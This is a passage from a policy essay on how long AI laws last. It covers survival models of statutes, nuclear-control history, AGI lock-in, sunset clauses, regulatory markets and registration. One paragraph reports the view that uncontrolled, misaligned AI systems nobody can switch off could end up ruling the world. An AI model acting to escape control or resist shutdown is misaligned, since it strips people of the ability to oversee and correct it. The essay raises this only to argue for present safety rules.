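These pressures don't fall equally on every part of a template. As John Bell, a comparative lawyer, argues in *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, how far a legal approach can change depends on how embedded it is, meaning how many other parts of the law rely on it. A training compute threshold (the amount of computation above which a model falls under a law) might be easy to replace if it appears in one clause, but a definition of "AI system" is much harder to change once insurance contracts, liability rules and procurement law have borrowed it.

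### How long policies have lasted

Even if most of these arguments are true, the effects they describe could be too small to make much difference to how long laws last. The best test is by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who compared policies that narrowly passed with policies that narrowly failed in American state referendums since 1900. He tracked more than 800, all decided within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Luck plays a large part in votes this close, so the two groups should be alike in other respects, and any later difference between them is probably an effect of the vote.

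A century later, just under 80 percent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed. This gap of about 40 points is a better measure of how strongly an early choice binds than the survival rate of the policies that passed, because voters or legislators later adopted many of the policies that had failed. The gap also shows that rejecting a policy can have effects as lasting as adopting one.

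But Freitas-Groff found no sign that policies built up their own support, as Pierson's theory would predict. His data best fit the explanation that people stop paying attention after the vote. Policies that got more news coverage or directly affected more people were somewhat less persistent. I therefore hesitate to apply the 40-point gap to AI, which is likely to stay in the news much longer than a typical ballot measure. He also found that failed proposals often pass later in a weaker form where there is more room to bargain, as with taxes and bills in Congress.

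Congress amends some significant laws soon after passing them and leaves others alone. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws written by strong, unified ones. Divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate at the time of enactment also affected durability, as did later politics and the courts. In a later grant report, they again found that Congress amended laws sooner if it had passed them under divided government. An AI law that passes because each faction got its favourite clause may therefore be less durable than its broad support suggests.

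However, an amendment does not always replace the template. A count of amendments would include the one that added cars to the old liquor law, even though that amendment made the template more important by extending it to more vehicles.

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) studied the federal domestic programmes that Congress created between 1971 and 2003. They found that many ended, and that programmes were more vulnerable when the partisan make-up of Congress had shifted since their creation. Legislators have regular occasions to cut spending programmes, which need continued funding. But a licensing duty or a liability shield can continue for decades without a vote, so regulation of technology may well last longer than these programmes did.

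Agencies fall somewhere in between. In the 1970s Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of the 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923 were still there in 1973, which means about a third of one percent disappeared each year. David Lewis objects in *Confronting the Myth of Agency Immortality* that focusing on cabinet agencies and leaving out bodies such as independent regulatory commissions could make agencies in general look more secure than they are. A new AI regulator might be one of the less secure kind.

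### A simple survival model

None of these studies measured how long AI laws last, and most AI laws are too new for anyone to do so. A simple model can still show what different lifespans would imply. Let *p* be the chance that legislators overhaul a law in any one year, meaning that they replace its main duties or institutions rather than just adjust a number. If *p* is the same every year, the law survives *t* years with probability (1 − *p*)^*t*.

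| Yearly chance of overhaul | Still in place after 3 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 15% | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

If a law has a 5 percent chance of ending each year, it has an even chance of lasting about thirteen and a half years. At 15 percent, that falls to a little over four years. Someone who thinks that laws seldom last for decades could accept either rate.

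Yet under both rates the law will probably still be in place after three years. Its chance of lasting that long falls below half only if the yearly chance of an overhaul exceeds about 21 percent. Today's law, even if it is not especially durable, will therefore probably still be in force if far more capable AI arrives within a few years, but probably not if that takes thirty years.

The same calculation can include uncertainty about the date. Suppose such systems are equally likely to arrive in 3, 10 or 30 years. The probability that today's law would still be in place when they arrive is then 0.56 at the lower rate and 0.27 at the higher one. Nearly all of the second figure comes from the 3-year and 10-year cases.

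The result for the next three years hardly depends on increasing returns. A law only a few years old has few precedents, and companies have had little time to build their operations around it. It survives mainly because drafting and passing a replacement takes time. Pierson's mechanisms would matter more over ten or thirty years, when they could lower the yearly chance of an overhaul.

### Whether the yearly chance is constant

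The model's weakest assumption is that a law is as likely to be overhauled in its first year as in its twentieth. In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), Anthony Downs claimed that government bureaus become less likely to die as they age, and increasing returns would have the same effect on laws. Most of the changes Freitas-Groff recorded also came in the first few decades. Suppose the chance of an overhaul is 15 percent in each of the first three years and 2 percent a year after that. The law then has a 61 percent chance of surviving three years, a 53 percent chance of surviving ten, and a 36 percent chance of surviving thirty. Early revision matters a great deal in this version, because a law that isn't revised early may last a very long time.

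Daniel Carpenter and David Lewis tested Downs's claim on US agencies created between 1946 and 1997. In *Political Learning from Rare Events* they argue that politicians end an agency only after they have learned enough about it to judge that it is failing. The risk of termination should then be low at first, rise as evidence comes in, and fall again for the agencies judged to be working. The death rate in their data rose and fell strongly with age, as they predicted. If AI laws follow the same pattern, they would be safer in their first few years than the constant rate implies. A law with a 2 percent chance of being ended in each of the first three years and a 15 percent chance in each of the next seven has a 0.94 probability of surviving three years but only a 0.30 probability of surviving ten.

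Revisions also cluster because wars, scandals and disasters can lead legislators to change many laws at once. For a single law, this hardly changes the first row of the table, as long as such shocks arrive at random. If a shock has a 10 percent chance of occurring each year and causes an overhaul 40 percent of the time, and the chance of an overhaul in a quiet year is 1 percent, the average is still about 5 percent a year. But a government that hopes at least one of its three AI statutes will survive has less protection than it thinks, because the same shock could remove all three.

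The bigger problem is that the arrival of far more capable AI could itself be the shock. At a 5 percent yearly rate, a law has an 86 percent chance of still being in force if such systems appear three years from now. If their arrival then creates a 50 percent chance that legislators replace the law, its chance of surviving the transition falls to 43 percent. The model is therefore much better at predicting which law will apply at the start than which will apply a few years later. The law in force at the start could still matter a lot. Although Congress moved quickly after the wagon ruling, officials had only the old law's powers until the new clause passed.

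## The case that advanced AI will sweep today's frameworks aside

Laws usually change only as fast as elections, lawsuits and committee hearings allow. In 2025 William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who study the long-term effects of AI, argued that technology may soon change much faster. They think this century will more likely than not bring an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over most research, including research on AI, and produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. If the technological progress of the century after 1925 had happened in ten years, legislators would have had to deal with the atomic bomb in 1927 and the web less than five years later.

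If the rate at which laws are replaced depends on technological change rather than the passing of time, most of today's laws would be gone within a few years of such rapid progress. A law with a 5 percent chance of being overhauled each year has an 86 percent chance of lasting three years. If each year brought ten years' worth of pressure for change, that chance would fall to 21 percent. This calculation is a reconstruction of the argument, and it assumes that legislatures speed up as much as laboratories do, which MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves doubt.

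### How today's law could lose its hold

A crisis can bring proposals into mainstream politics that would normally look naive. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the years from 1944 to 1951, when influential Americans seriously considered giving up their country's monopoly on the atomic bomb. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer helped to write for the State Department, proposed a United Nations authority that would own all the raw material for atomic energy, run the mines and refineries, and do all the work that had military uses. Countries would need its licence to run civilian power plants. The authority would spread its own plants around the world so that no country would be left with all of them if the scheme collapsed.

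The proposal intruded further on national territory than anything in the new UN Charter, yet within three months the US government had presented a revised version as official policy. Its delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, told the UN's atomic energy commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recalls in an article for the Carnegie Endowment. Zaidi and Dafoe think it helped that the technology was spectacularly disruptive and that ordinary international politics seemed to have failed. Advanced AI could create both conditions. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them make a similar point, that a transformative technology can briefly make ambitious proposals viable, even if most of those proposals fail.

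The things today's laws regulate may also stop mattering or stop existing. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that most of the problems of the Industrial Revolution were not about steam engines or spinning jennies. Rules on how a company tests its AI models would do little about swarms of tiny military drones that those models helped to design, or about who may mine an asteroid. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* that future AI may not come in separate units, and could be a mass of computation with few discernible individuals. We infer that a law requiring developers to test a model before release would have little to apply to if systems never stop learning and nobody can say where one ends and the next begins.

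Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is the standard example of a rule that outlived its purpose. Parliament was worried about steam engines of up to fourteen tons on roads built for horses, so it required every self-propelled road vehicle to have a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk sixty yards ahead with a red flag. It also set a speed limit of four miles an hour, or two in towns. The act made no distinction by weight, so cars of about a ton fell under the same rules when they appeared in the 1880s. In 1896 Parliament exempted light vehicles from those rules and let them travel at up to fourteen miles an hour.

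The badly outdated framework did fall, but only 31 years after Parliament passed it and about a decade after the first petrol cars. Until then the law applied to cars too, because "locomotive" was a broad enough category to cover them, and critics have blamed the act ever since for Britain's late start in car making. An AI law with a broad definition could likewise keep imposing duties that no longer make sense on systems its drafters never imagined.

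Governments might also bypass ordinary regulation by treating AI as a matter of national security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have its own project to build artificial general intelligence. Hatz lists several similar proposals, including an effort modelled on the Manhattan Project. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have suggested that rival states could deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to attack the infrastructure it would need. Officials would then probably settle the main questions about the most capable systems through secret orders, military budgets and threats, though product safety law might still govern chatbots.

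The wartime atomic project shows that a government can develop a major technology before passing a law on it. President Roosevelt authorized the project in 1941, and Congress passed no law on atomic energy until 1946. The project also shows that secrecy leads to poor decisions. In January 1946, American war planners assumed they had 196 atomic bombs when the country had about seven. Unlike the early atomic bomb, AI is already a product that private companies build and sell around the world. A government that took over the leading laboratories would therefore still need some law for everyone else, and keeping the existing law would be easiest.

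AI could also make laws easier to write and revise. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI advisers could design better regulations and identify ones to repeal. If so, some of the obstacles to changing old rules would shrink. An agency that now spends years on economic analysis and replies to objections might finish in days. But its opponents would have the same tools, and could file more objections and better lawsuits. A bill would still have to pass the same veto points in Congress. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that new institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and that superintelligence wouldn't necessarily shorten this much. The argument is therefore strongest for technical rules that an agency can change alone.

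The bleakest version of this case is that law will stop mattering because people will no longer be in charge. Finnveden and colleagues think that if developers keep building more capable systems without learning to control their goals, those systems will probably end up ruling the world. Courts can fine a company or imprison its managers, but they would have no power over a system that nobody could switch off. But this is a poor reason to disregard present law. If there is a serious chance of losing control, rules that affect how carefully companies build these systems could matter more than any later ones, even if they last only a few years.

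### What crises enact

The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1982 that what governments do in a crisis depends on the ideas lying around. The atomic proposals fit this well, because officials kept rewriting one another's drafts. In November 1945 the science administrator Vannevar Bush proposed that the United States give up its bombs in stages. A month later the State Department adapted his proposal but dropped the requirement that each stage be completed before the next began. Baruch disliked being a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report, but he based his own plan on it. He returned mining and refining to private industry and demanded swift punishment for violators, which the great powers could not veto.

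Events in Washington followed the same pattern. Congress had a bill backed by the military by October 1945 and a rival bill by December, and it spent months arguing over how much control the armed forces should have. The Atomic Energy Act became law in August 1946, a year after Hiroshima, and radically gave a new federal commission ownership of all the fissionable material in the country. This is good evidence that a crisis can produce a law far outside the usual range. It is also evidence that the choice may be limited to the drafts that exist in the first few months.

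Where a technology already has its own law, a crisis may produce only a stricter version of that law. In 1838, after boiler explosions had killed hundreds of people, Congress required inspections of steamboats, but it left local judges to appoint the inspectors and did not define what counted as safe. In July 1852 at least seventy people died in the loss of the steamboat *Henry Clay* near New York, and Congress passed a new act 33 days later. It added boiler tests and licences for pilots and engineers, but it was formally an amendment to the 1838 law and still relied on local inspectors. Congress did not create a national inspection service with broad powers until 1871, 19 years after it tightened the requirements and six years after the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed well over a thousand people. Other crises have had larger effects, as when drug disasters led Congress to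 require approval before drugs could be sold.

Even failed proposals can be taken up again. Hatz notes that in 2024 Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control as a possible model for AI and other new technologies. If a crisis comes, legislators are likely to look first at the bills, agencies and analogies that people are arguing about now, so today's frameworks can have influence even if they don't stay in force.

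The larger objection is that an opening for new rules does not guarantee agreement on them. In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The plan would have started with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything of similar value. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium reserves and the state of its research, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. The Soviet counterproposal had the opposite fault, because it would have required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months.

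Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet secrets, and Stalin had already committed to building a bomb. Many American officials were lukewarm too, partly because they expected their monopoly to last for years. According to *You need to know about the Baruch plan*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the talks dragged on until the first Soviet test in 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency came later.

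This is a single case, and some of the ways AI differs from it make international control easier, while others make it harder. The United States and China trade far more than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946. But inspectors would probably find it harder to verify what an AI developer is doing than to find a uranium plant, and there may be no disaster like Hiroshima to show people the danger beforehand. The episode suggests that a crisis is more likely to change domestic law than to create a powerful international body. When an international scheme fails, countries fall back on their own laws, as the United States did on the Atomic Energy Act.

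### Institutions that AI could preserve

Finnveden and colleagues argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could prevent sweeping change, because it would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. Governments have been unstable because other countries invaded them, leaders died, new technologies changed what people valued, or their own soldiers and officials rebelled. AGI could weaken all of these causes.

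The process would begin with a more exact record of what the founders wanted. A written constitution leaves gaps, and later readers can't ask its writers how to fill them. An AI system could discuss thousands of hard cases with the founders, and the institution could store copies of it in many places. Comparing the copies makes storage errors easy to control. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, a majority vote is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time with three copies and about 0.001 percent with five.

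An AI system's goals could shift as it learned about a changing world, even if the original system were stored perfectly. For difficult decisions, the institution could therefore start a fresh copy of the original, brief it and ask for a ruling. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution in place of the Supreme Court. The institution could also reset working systems often and have other systems supervise them. AI soldiers and police with the same goals would enforce the rulings, and unlike human ones they would have no reason to join a coup.

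MacAskill describes a government that starts out able to secure its power for only ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls from one stage to the next. If the risk stays at 10 percent in every stage, the government has only a 35 percent chance of getting through ten stages. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves with each stage, the government has an 81 percent chance of never losing power. Real governments would face some risks that they couldn't keep halving.

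Finnveden and colleagues are fairly confident about storage and about an already dominant institution's ability to defend itself, but less confident that anyone can give AI systems the intended goals and keep them from drifting. They argue that this is easier than the usual problem of aligning AI, because human-level systems would be enough and a dominant institution could ban less reliable competitors. Their claim about millions of years also assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution. A single country could try something similar within its borders, but it would remain exposed to the others. Removing death might also matter less than it seems. They cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

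They also argue mainly that such institutions are possible, and say much less about how likely people are to build them. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in as a weak point of his case that this may be the most important century in history, and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who then worked out the argument more fully with Finnveden and Shulman. The fuller version does more to supply the missing rigour than to explain why people would build such institutions. MacAskill's explanation is that leaders have often tried to entrench themselves, and would have more reason to do so during an upheaval that threatened their power.

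For law, the most doubtful step is the inference that because something could last, today's law would. A government with this kind of power could write a new constitution, and it has no obvious reason to preserve a licensing regime for language models. It would instead preserve the distribution of power and perhaps a few basic principles. Present law can still affect both by influencing who owns the most capable systems, who may give them orders and whether anyone else can inspect them. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI system should do if it has been instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the President, and the President gives an order that may be unconstitutional. A rule that settled this early might be built into the systems that later enforce the law, which would make it much harder to repeal than an ordinary statute.

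### Decisions that cannot wait

Some people would leave most of these problems to superintelligent AI, provided that humans can align it first. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree for some problems, such as controlling nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late. They disagree for problems that could do harm before superintelligence is available to help. For example, someone might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a government, and would then control the superintelligence that was supposed to solve the problem.

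Time is also short for decisions that take long to prepare. Officials serve terms of several years, and new institutions need staff who understand their work. A number in an AI law, such as a compute threshold, can therefore wait if a regulator has the power to change it. The choice of regulator is harder to put off, and the steamboat laws suggest that legislators are also slowest to correct it.

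MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about precedents. Countries are now forming norms on autonomous weapons, and the last major treaty on outer space has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. The space treaty is weaker evidence than it looks, because for most of that time few countries could do much in space that would have strained it, whereas a treaty on AI would come under strain almost at once.

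Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Two rivals might both prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources to a 20 percent chance of controlling everything, because the first fifth is worth far more to them than the last. Once one of them has won, it has little reason to share. The Baruch Plan, presented in June 1946, came too late for such a bargain because only the United States had the bomb by then.

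## The case for laws that can be revised

How long a framework binds depends partly on its drafting. A legislature that expects AI to change can give its law an expiry date, order a regulator to review it, or let an agency alter the parts most likely to go out of date. Supporters of this approach accept that early choices are hard to undo, but think careful drafting can make it easier. Like Collingridge, they assume that lawmakers cannot foresee a new technology's effects well. Skladany points out in *Adaptive AI Laws* that lawmakers who act too early may discourage discoveries, while those who wait may face new billionaires ready to capture their regulators.

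### Who can change what

| Device | Who makes the change | What can change | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The legislature, by a set date | Anything in the law | The law lapses |
| Mandatory review | Usually an agency, on a fixed cycle | Whatever the law lets the agency revise | The old rule stays |
| Adjustable threshold | An agency, whenever it completes the procedure | A number, and sometimes the measure behind it | The old number stays |
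| Technology-neutral wording | Courts and agencies, case by case | Which products the words cover | The words stay, and may cover new products anyway |
| Experimental legislation | An agency during the trial, then the legislature | The duties of firms in the trial | The trial ends |

A sunset clause changes what legislators can do by blocking a bill. Blocking a bill normally protects the existing law, but once that law has an expiry date, blocking its renewal ends it. Under the Texas sunset system, the legislature must pass a bill to continue an agency, typically for another 12 years, according to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Report to the 89th Legislature* (2025). The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) describes the review process. The agency evaluates itself, and the commission's staff then make their own study of its performance, its costs and whether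 the state needs it. The commission holds public hearings and recommends that legislators keep, reform or abolish the agency.

Automatic expiry is risky for a safety law. If Congress deadlocked over renewing a testing duty for frontier models, the duty would end even if most members wanted to keep it. A mandatory review avoids this problem because the old rule stays in force until someone replaces it. For the same reason, officials who miss the review deadline face much milder consequences.

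An agency can usually change a number faster than a legislature can amend a statute. The European Commission, for example, can update the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act. The US Federal Communications Commission can "forbear" from applying parts of telecoms law, and the Food and Drug Administration can approve changes to medical software in advance through change control plans. But the legislature decides which parts of the law an agency may alter, so these powers help only if the drafters guessed correctly which parts would go out of date.

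Technology-neutral wording describes what a thing does and leaves out how it works. The clause that added cars to the old liquor law also covered other conveyances, so it could apply to motorboats without another amendment. Broad wording can also cover things that nobody meant to regulate, as Britain's Locomotive Act did with light cars.

Experimental legislation applies or suspends a rule for a limited time so that officials can see what happens. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) let the state ease regulation temporarily while a company pilots an AI product, and created a "learning laboratory" to study technologies, risks and policy. Texas has had a similar programme since January 2026, with a regulatory sandbox in which companies can test AI without a licence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Bill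 (HB 149)*. Officials can learn a lot from these pilots about products that fail often and mildly, but are unlikely to see a rare catastrophic failure.

### Planned adaptation

A scheduled review achieves little if the reviewers have no new evidence. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) therefore reserve the term "planned adaptation" for programmes that both commit in advance to re-examining a policy from scratch and systematically gather new facts for that review. They collected 32 American initiatives for revisiting existing rules, mostly on health, safety and the environment, and found that only five did both.

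They dropped more than half of the 32 because they could not confirm that the initiative had gone ahead or that it had affected the substance of any rule. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and they found no confirmation that any agency had kept them. Some agencies had changed rules without learning anything new, while others had learned something but left their rules as they were. The road safety regulator, for instance, published studies of how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case where it had used a study to adjust a rule.

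The Environmental Protection Agency's air quality standards are the most developed of the five. In 1977 Congress ordered the agency to review each standard every five years, a requirement it added at the last minute while reconciling two versions of a bill. The agency's researchers summarize the science on a pollutant, a committee of outside specialists checks their work, and policy officials then decide whether to recommend a new standard. The agency has often missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued. Even so, it has tightened some standards and relaxed others.

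Its standard for airborne particles at first covered all suspended particles, because regulators were worried about visible black smoke. Studies then linked the health damage more closely to small particles, so the agency switched to measuring only those under 10 micrometres across and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Changing the limit on total particles would not have corrected the original mistake of counting particles of every size. Training compute is likewise an early and convenient proxy for what a model can do. A regulator that can change a compute threshold but not replace it with another measure could face the same problem.

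In air safety, reviews follow accidents rather than a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident, and it also studies near misses. It became independent in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners had failed in flight and critics had accused the Federal Aviation Administration and others of resisting its recommendations. The authorities have since adopted more than 80 percent of its recommendations across all forms of transport. This approach probably suits AI better than a five-year review cycle, because several generations of models can appear between scheduled reviews.

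Planned adaptation is rare partly because regulators dislike it. Officials told McCray and colleagues that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones. They also have to persuade companies to obey a rule that might soon disappear, and they may look weak if they reverse themselves. Companies and campaigners have not pushed for regular reviews either. McCray and colleagues suggest that companies may prefer a bad rule to a changing one, and that campaigners may fear they would lose if they had to argue the same issue repeatedly. Where planned adaptation exists, someone outside the agency usually imposed it. Reviews also need steady funding. American scientists used to update recommended nutrient intakes about every five years, but after their core funding ended in 1995 they did so only when they could find sponsors.

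Interest in the approach has grown since then. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a 2016 international conference that considered using it for self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

### Regulatory markets

An agency that is allowed to update its rules still has to know what to write. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) doubt that governments can keep up with AI. They propose that governments set goals and license private regulators to work out how to meet them. Gillian Hadfield is a law and policy scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies such a system would regulate.

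Their main example concerns red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The government would first choose an outcome, such as high confidence that a frontier model does not make it easier for terrorists to produce biological weapons. It would also set a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed private regulator. Companies and non-profits that wanted a licence would submit their methods to an expert group, which would judge whether those methods could achieve the outcome. Each developer would then choose a licensed regulator, pay it and follow its requirements. The government would keep checking the regulators' results, and could suspend or revoke the licence of any that fell short.

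The private regulators could change their tests whenever models changed, without waiting for new legislation. They would have a reason to invest in better tests, because a cheaper or less burdensome method would win customers as long as it still met the government's goal. One regulator could hold licences in several countries, so a developer could take a single set of tests even if the governments disagreed about methods, although the targets might still differ.

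The obvious objection is that companies would be paying their own regulators, who might compete by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge two bad precedents. Credit rating agencies misjudged risky investments before the 2008 financial crisis, when they were largely free from liability and no government body formally supervised them. The FAA relied heavily on Boeing to certify the 737 MAX and had too little money to oversee the work properly, as government inspectors repeatedly warned before two of the aircraft crashed.

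They reply that the government failed to supervise the intermediary in both cases, and that their system would require this supervision. Officials might have to watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and the regulators would have a reason to report rivals who cheated. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, adds that a private regulator caught falling short would lose its whole market. She thinks industry would probably be no more likely to capture private regulators than public ones, which depend on politicians for their budgets and often know less than the companies they oversee.

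This reply works best where failures are frequent enough to count. A government can compare the crash rates of self-driving cars under different regulators and withdraw the worst regulator's licence. It can't do the same for biological weapons, because the first clear evidence of failure might be an attack. Until then, officials themselves would have to judge the quality of the tests, which takes much of the expertise the system was meant to supply.

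Competition may also be hard to sustain. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers would be too few to support a competitive market in regulation, and few companies build frontier models. American stockbrokers already have a private regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which a federal agency supervises. The 1938 law behind this arrangement allowed several such bodies, but the Authority now has a monopoly, and some critics think it has come to resemble a government agency.

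Hadfield and Clark may also underestimate what governments can do alone. They describe a Chinese standard that requires a generative AI model to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer. Nobody yet knows how these rules affect the quality or cost of the systems, but they show that a government can write detailed technical requirements soon after a technology appears.

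### Registration

Hadfield argues that people debating AI law focus on what the rules should require and neglect the institutions that make them. She would start with registration, which commits legislators to very little. The developer of a frontier model would have to tell the government, in confidence, how much computation and data it used and where the data came from. It would also have to disclose which tests it ran and what it knows about the model's abilities and risks, but the model would not have to pass any test.

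Hadfield and two colleagues first proposed this in 2023, with a threshold just above OpenAI's GPT-4, the largest model then available. They meant it to mark the point at which the government no longer knew what companies were building, and they expected it to move. A threshold for disclosure can be rougher than one for safety duties, because a developer who is wrongly included only has to do some extra paperwork. But a small model with dangerous new abilities could fall below the threshold, and Hadfield accepts that smaller models may turn out to need regulation.

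Registration would also let the government act quickly. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers must check that someone is allowed to work, so the government could stop lawful sales by suspending the registration. This would do little about models that a developer uses only inside its own company, and Hadfield leaves open whether businesses should have to check the registration of open models they download for internal use.

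She wants a separate register for AI agents, which can sign contracts and carry out other tasks with little supervision. Someone with a claim against an agent could use it to find the person or company legally responsible for the agent, as people now do with company registers. If the law later let agents own property and be sued in their own right, the register would record their assets and duties.

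These proposals also borrow from registers of land, companies, cars and pesticides, but what they borrow leaves most later choices open. Who runs the register may matter more. Hadfield hopes that any future AI regulator will grow out of the register, and Pierson's account of increasing returns suggests that it might, whether or not the register is in the right department.

### How well the devices have worked

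Sunset reviews have the longest record. Daniels reports in *Termination, Innovation and the American States* that 36 states had adopted sunset laws since 1976 and that 12 of those states had suspended or repealed theirs. States had ended about 325 agencies, boards and other bodies by 1989. Florida had ended 90 agencies under its law but had created 104 new ones.

*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) reports that 11 states let 104 of the 505 boards and laws they reviewed lapse, or 21 percent. Ohio accounts for most of these lapses because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the figure is about 11 percent. If reviews take place every four to twelve years, a board or law has roughly a 1 to 3 percent chance of ending in any one year, below even the lower rate in the survival model above. But the model also counted major overhauls, and reviews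 often lead to changes. In an unscientific sample of 15 reports, Baugus and Bose found seven renewals with significant changes or recommendations, five without, two abolitions and one deferred decision.

Texas has similar results. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 603 reviews since 1977. The state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, about 7 percent of the number of reviews, and abolished another 54 but transferred or merged their work. In 2025 legislators ended the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to renew it, but moved the lottery to another department. These rates understate how often reviews lead to abolition when it is possible, since many reviews don't carry that threat. In the latest cycle, nine of the 12 bodies under review were not subject to abolition, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission.

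A review can also modernize a template without ending it. Texas cut the number of alcohol licence and permit types from 75 to 36 after a review in 2018–19. But most of the state's alcohol law dated from 1935, so it had changed little during four decades of the sunset system.

The US Internet Tax Freedom Act better shows what happens when a temporary law protects a growing industry. In 1998 Congress placed a three-year ban on new state and local taxes on internet access and on taxes that treated online sales worse than other sales. States that already taxed access could continue. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016) records that Congress extended the ban eight times, once for only 11 days, before making it permanent in 2016. The Senate vote was 75 to 20, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Congress enacts permanent ban on state and local internet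 taxes* (2016).

The expiry dates did give Congress chances to correct the law. Some states had begun to tax broadband over telephone lines (DSL), arguing that it was a telecommunications service and so outside the ban. When Congress renewed the law in 2004, it brought DSL under the ban and left internet phone calls outside it. In 2007 it ended the exemption for states that had since dropped their old taxes. The Congressional Research Service describes substantive changes in only these two of the eight extensions. Most of the five extensions in 2014 and 2015 passed as parts of large spending bills.

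The vote suggests that most senators still wanted the policy, so the act is not a clear case of lock-in. But the ban probably became easier to renew the longer it lasted. Thirteen states originally kept their taxes on access, and by 2016 only seven did, collecting about $563 million a year in total. By one estimate, states and localities could be forgoing up to $6.5 billion a year if all of them would otherwise have taxed access. But most states had less reason to fight the ban, because going without a tax they had never collected did not reduce their existing revenue. Congress, which made the decision, lost no revenue of its own. A proposed three-year pre-emption of state AI laws, under which federal law would displace them, could become permanent in the same way.

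Utah's experience is more encouraging for advocates of sunset clauses. Its AI Policy Act took effect in May 2024 and would have lapsed a year later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*. Among other things, it required people in licensed professions to tell clients when they were dealing with generative AI. In 2025 legislators extended the act to July 2027 and narrowed it in a companion bill. One renewal is little evidence, but the deadline came early enough that few firms can have built much around the original version.

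### Five open questions

Some people expect early choices to bind later governance, some expect advanced AI to make those choices obsolete, and some rely on laws that can be revised. They disagree on five questions, which older frameworks and the first AI laws can help to answer.

1. Can courts and agencies adapt a borrowed statute to a technology that its drafters never saw? If they can, a poor analogy does less damage and legislators have less need of expiry dates. Common carriage has been through this several times, from railways to the internet.
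2. Do the people who gain from a framework keep it in place? Platform immunity is a good test because it protects some of the world's richest companies.
3. Does the framework's test still measure the risk when the product changes in kind? An agency that can adjust the pass mark may still be giving the wrong test. Drug approval examines a product for particular uses, whereas a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses.
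4. Do rules written for one design fit the next? Nuclear regulators have faced this question with new types of reactor.
5. How quickly are existing AI laws going out of date? Colorado has already repealed its broad law on algorithmic discrimination and replaced it with lighter duties, according to Constangy's *AI Regulation in Flux*. That shows that a legislature can reverse itself quickly, but a law can also fall because its opponents gained influence while the technology it covered stayed much the same.

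## Common carriage: whether courts and agencies can adapt a borrowed statute

Common carriage began with innkeepers, ferrymen and carters. English courts have required inns to treat guests equally since at least the fourteenth century, according to *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a policy paper that proposes a related duty for AI companies. Travellers usually had only one ferry across a river, so without such a duty the ferryman could charge whatever he liked or refuse to carry a rival's goods.

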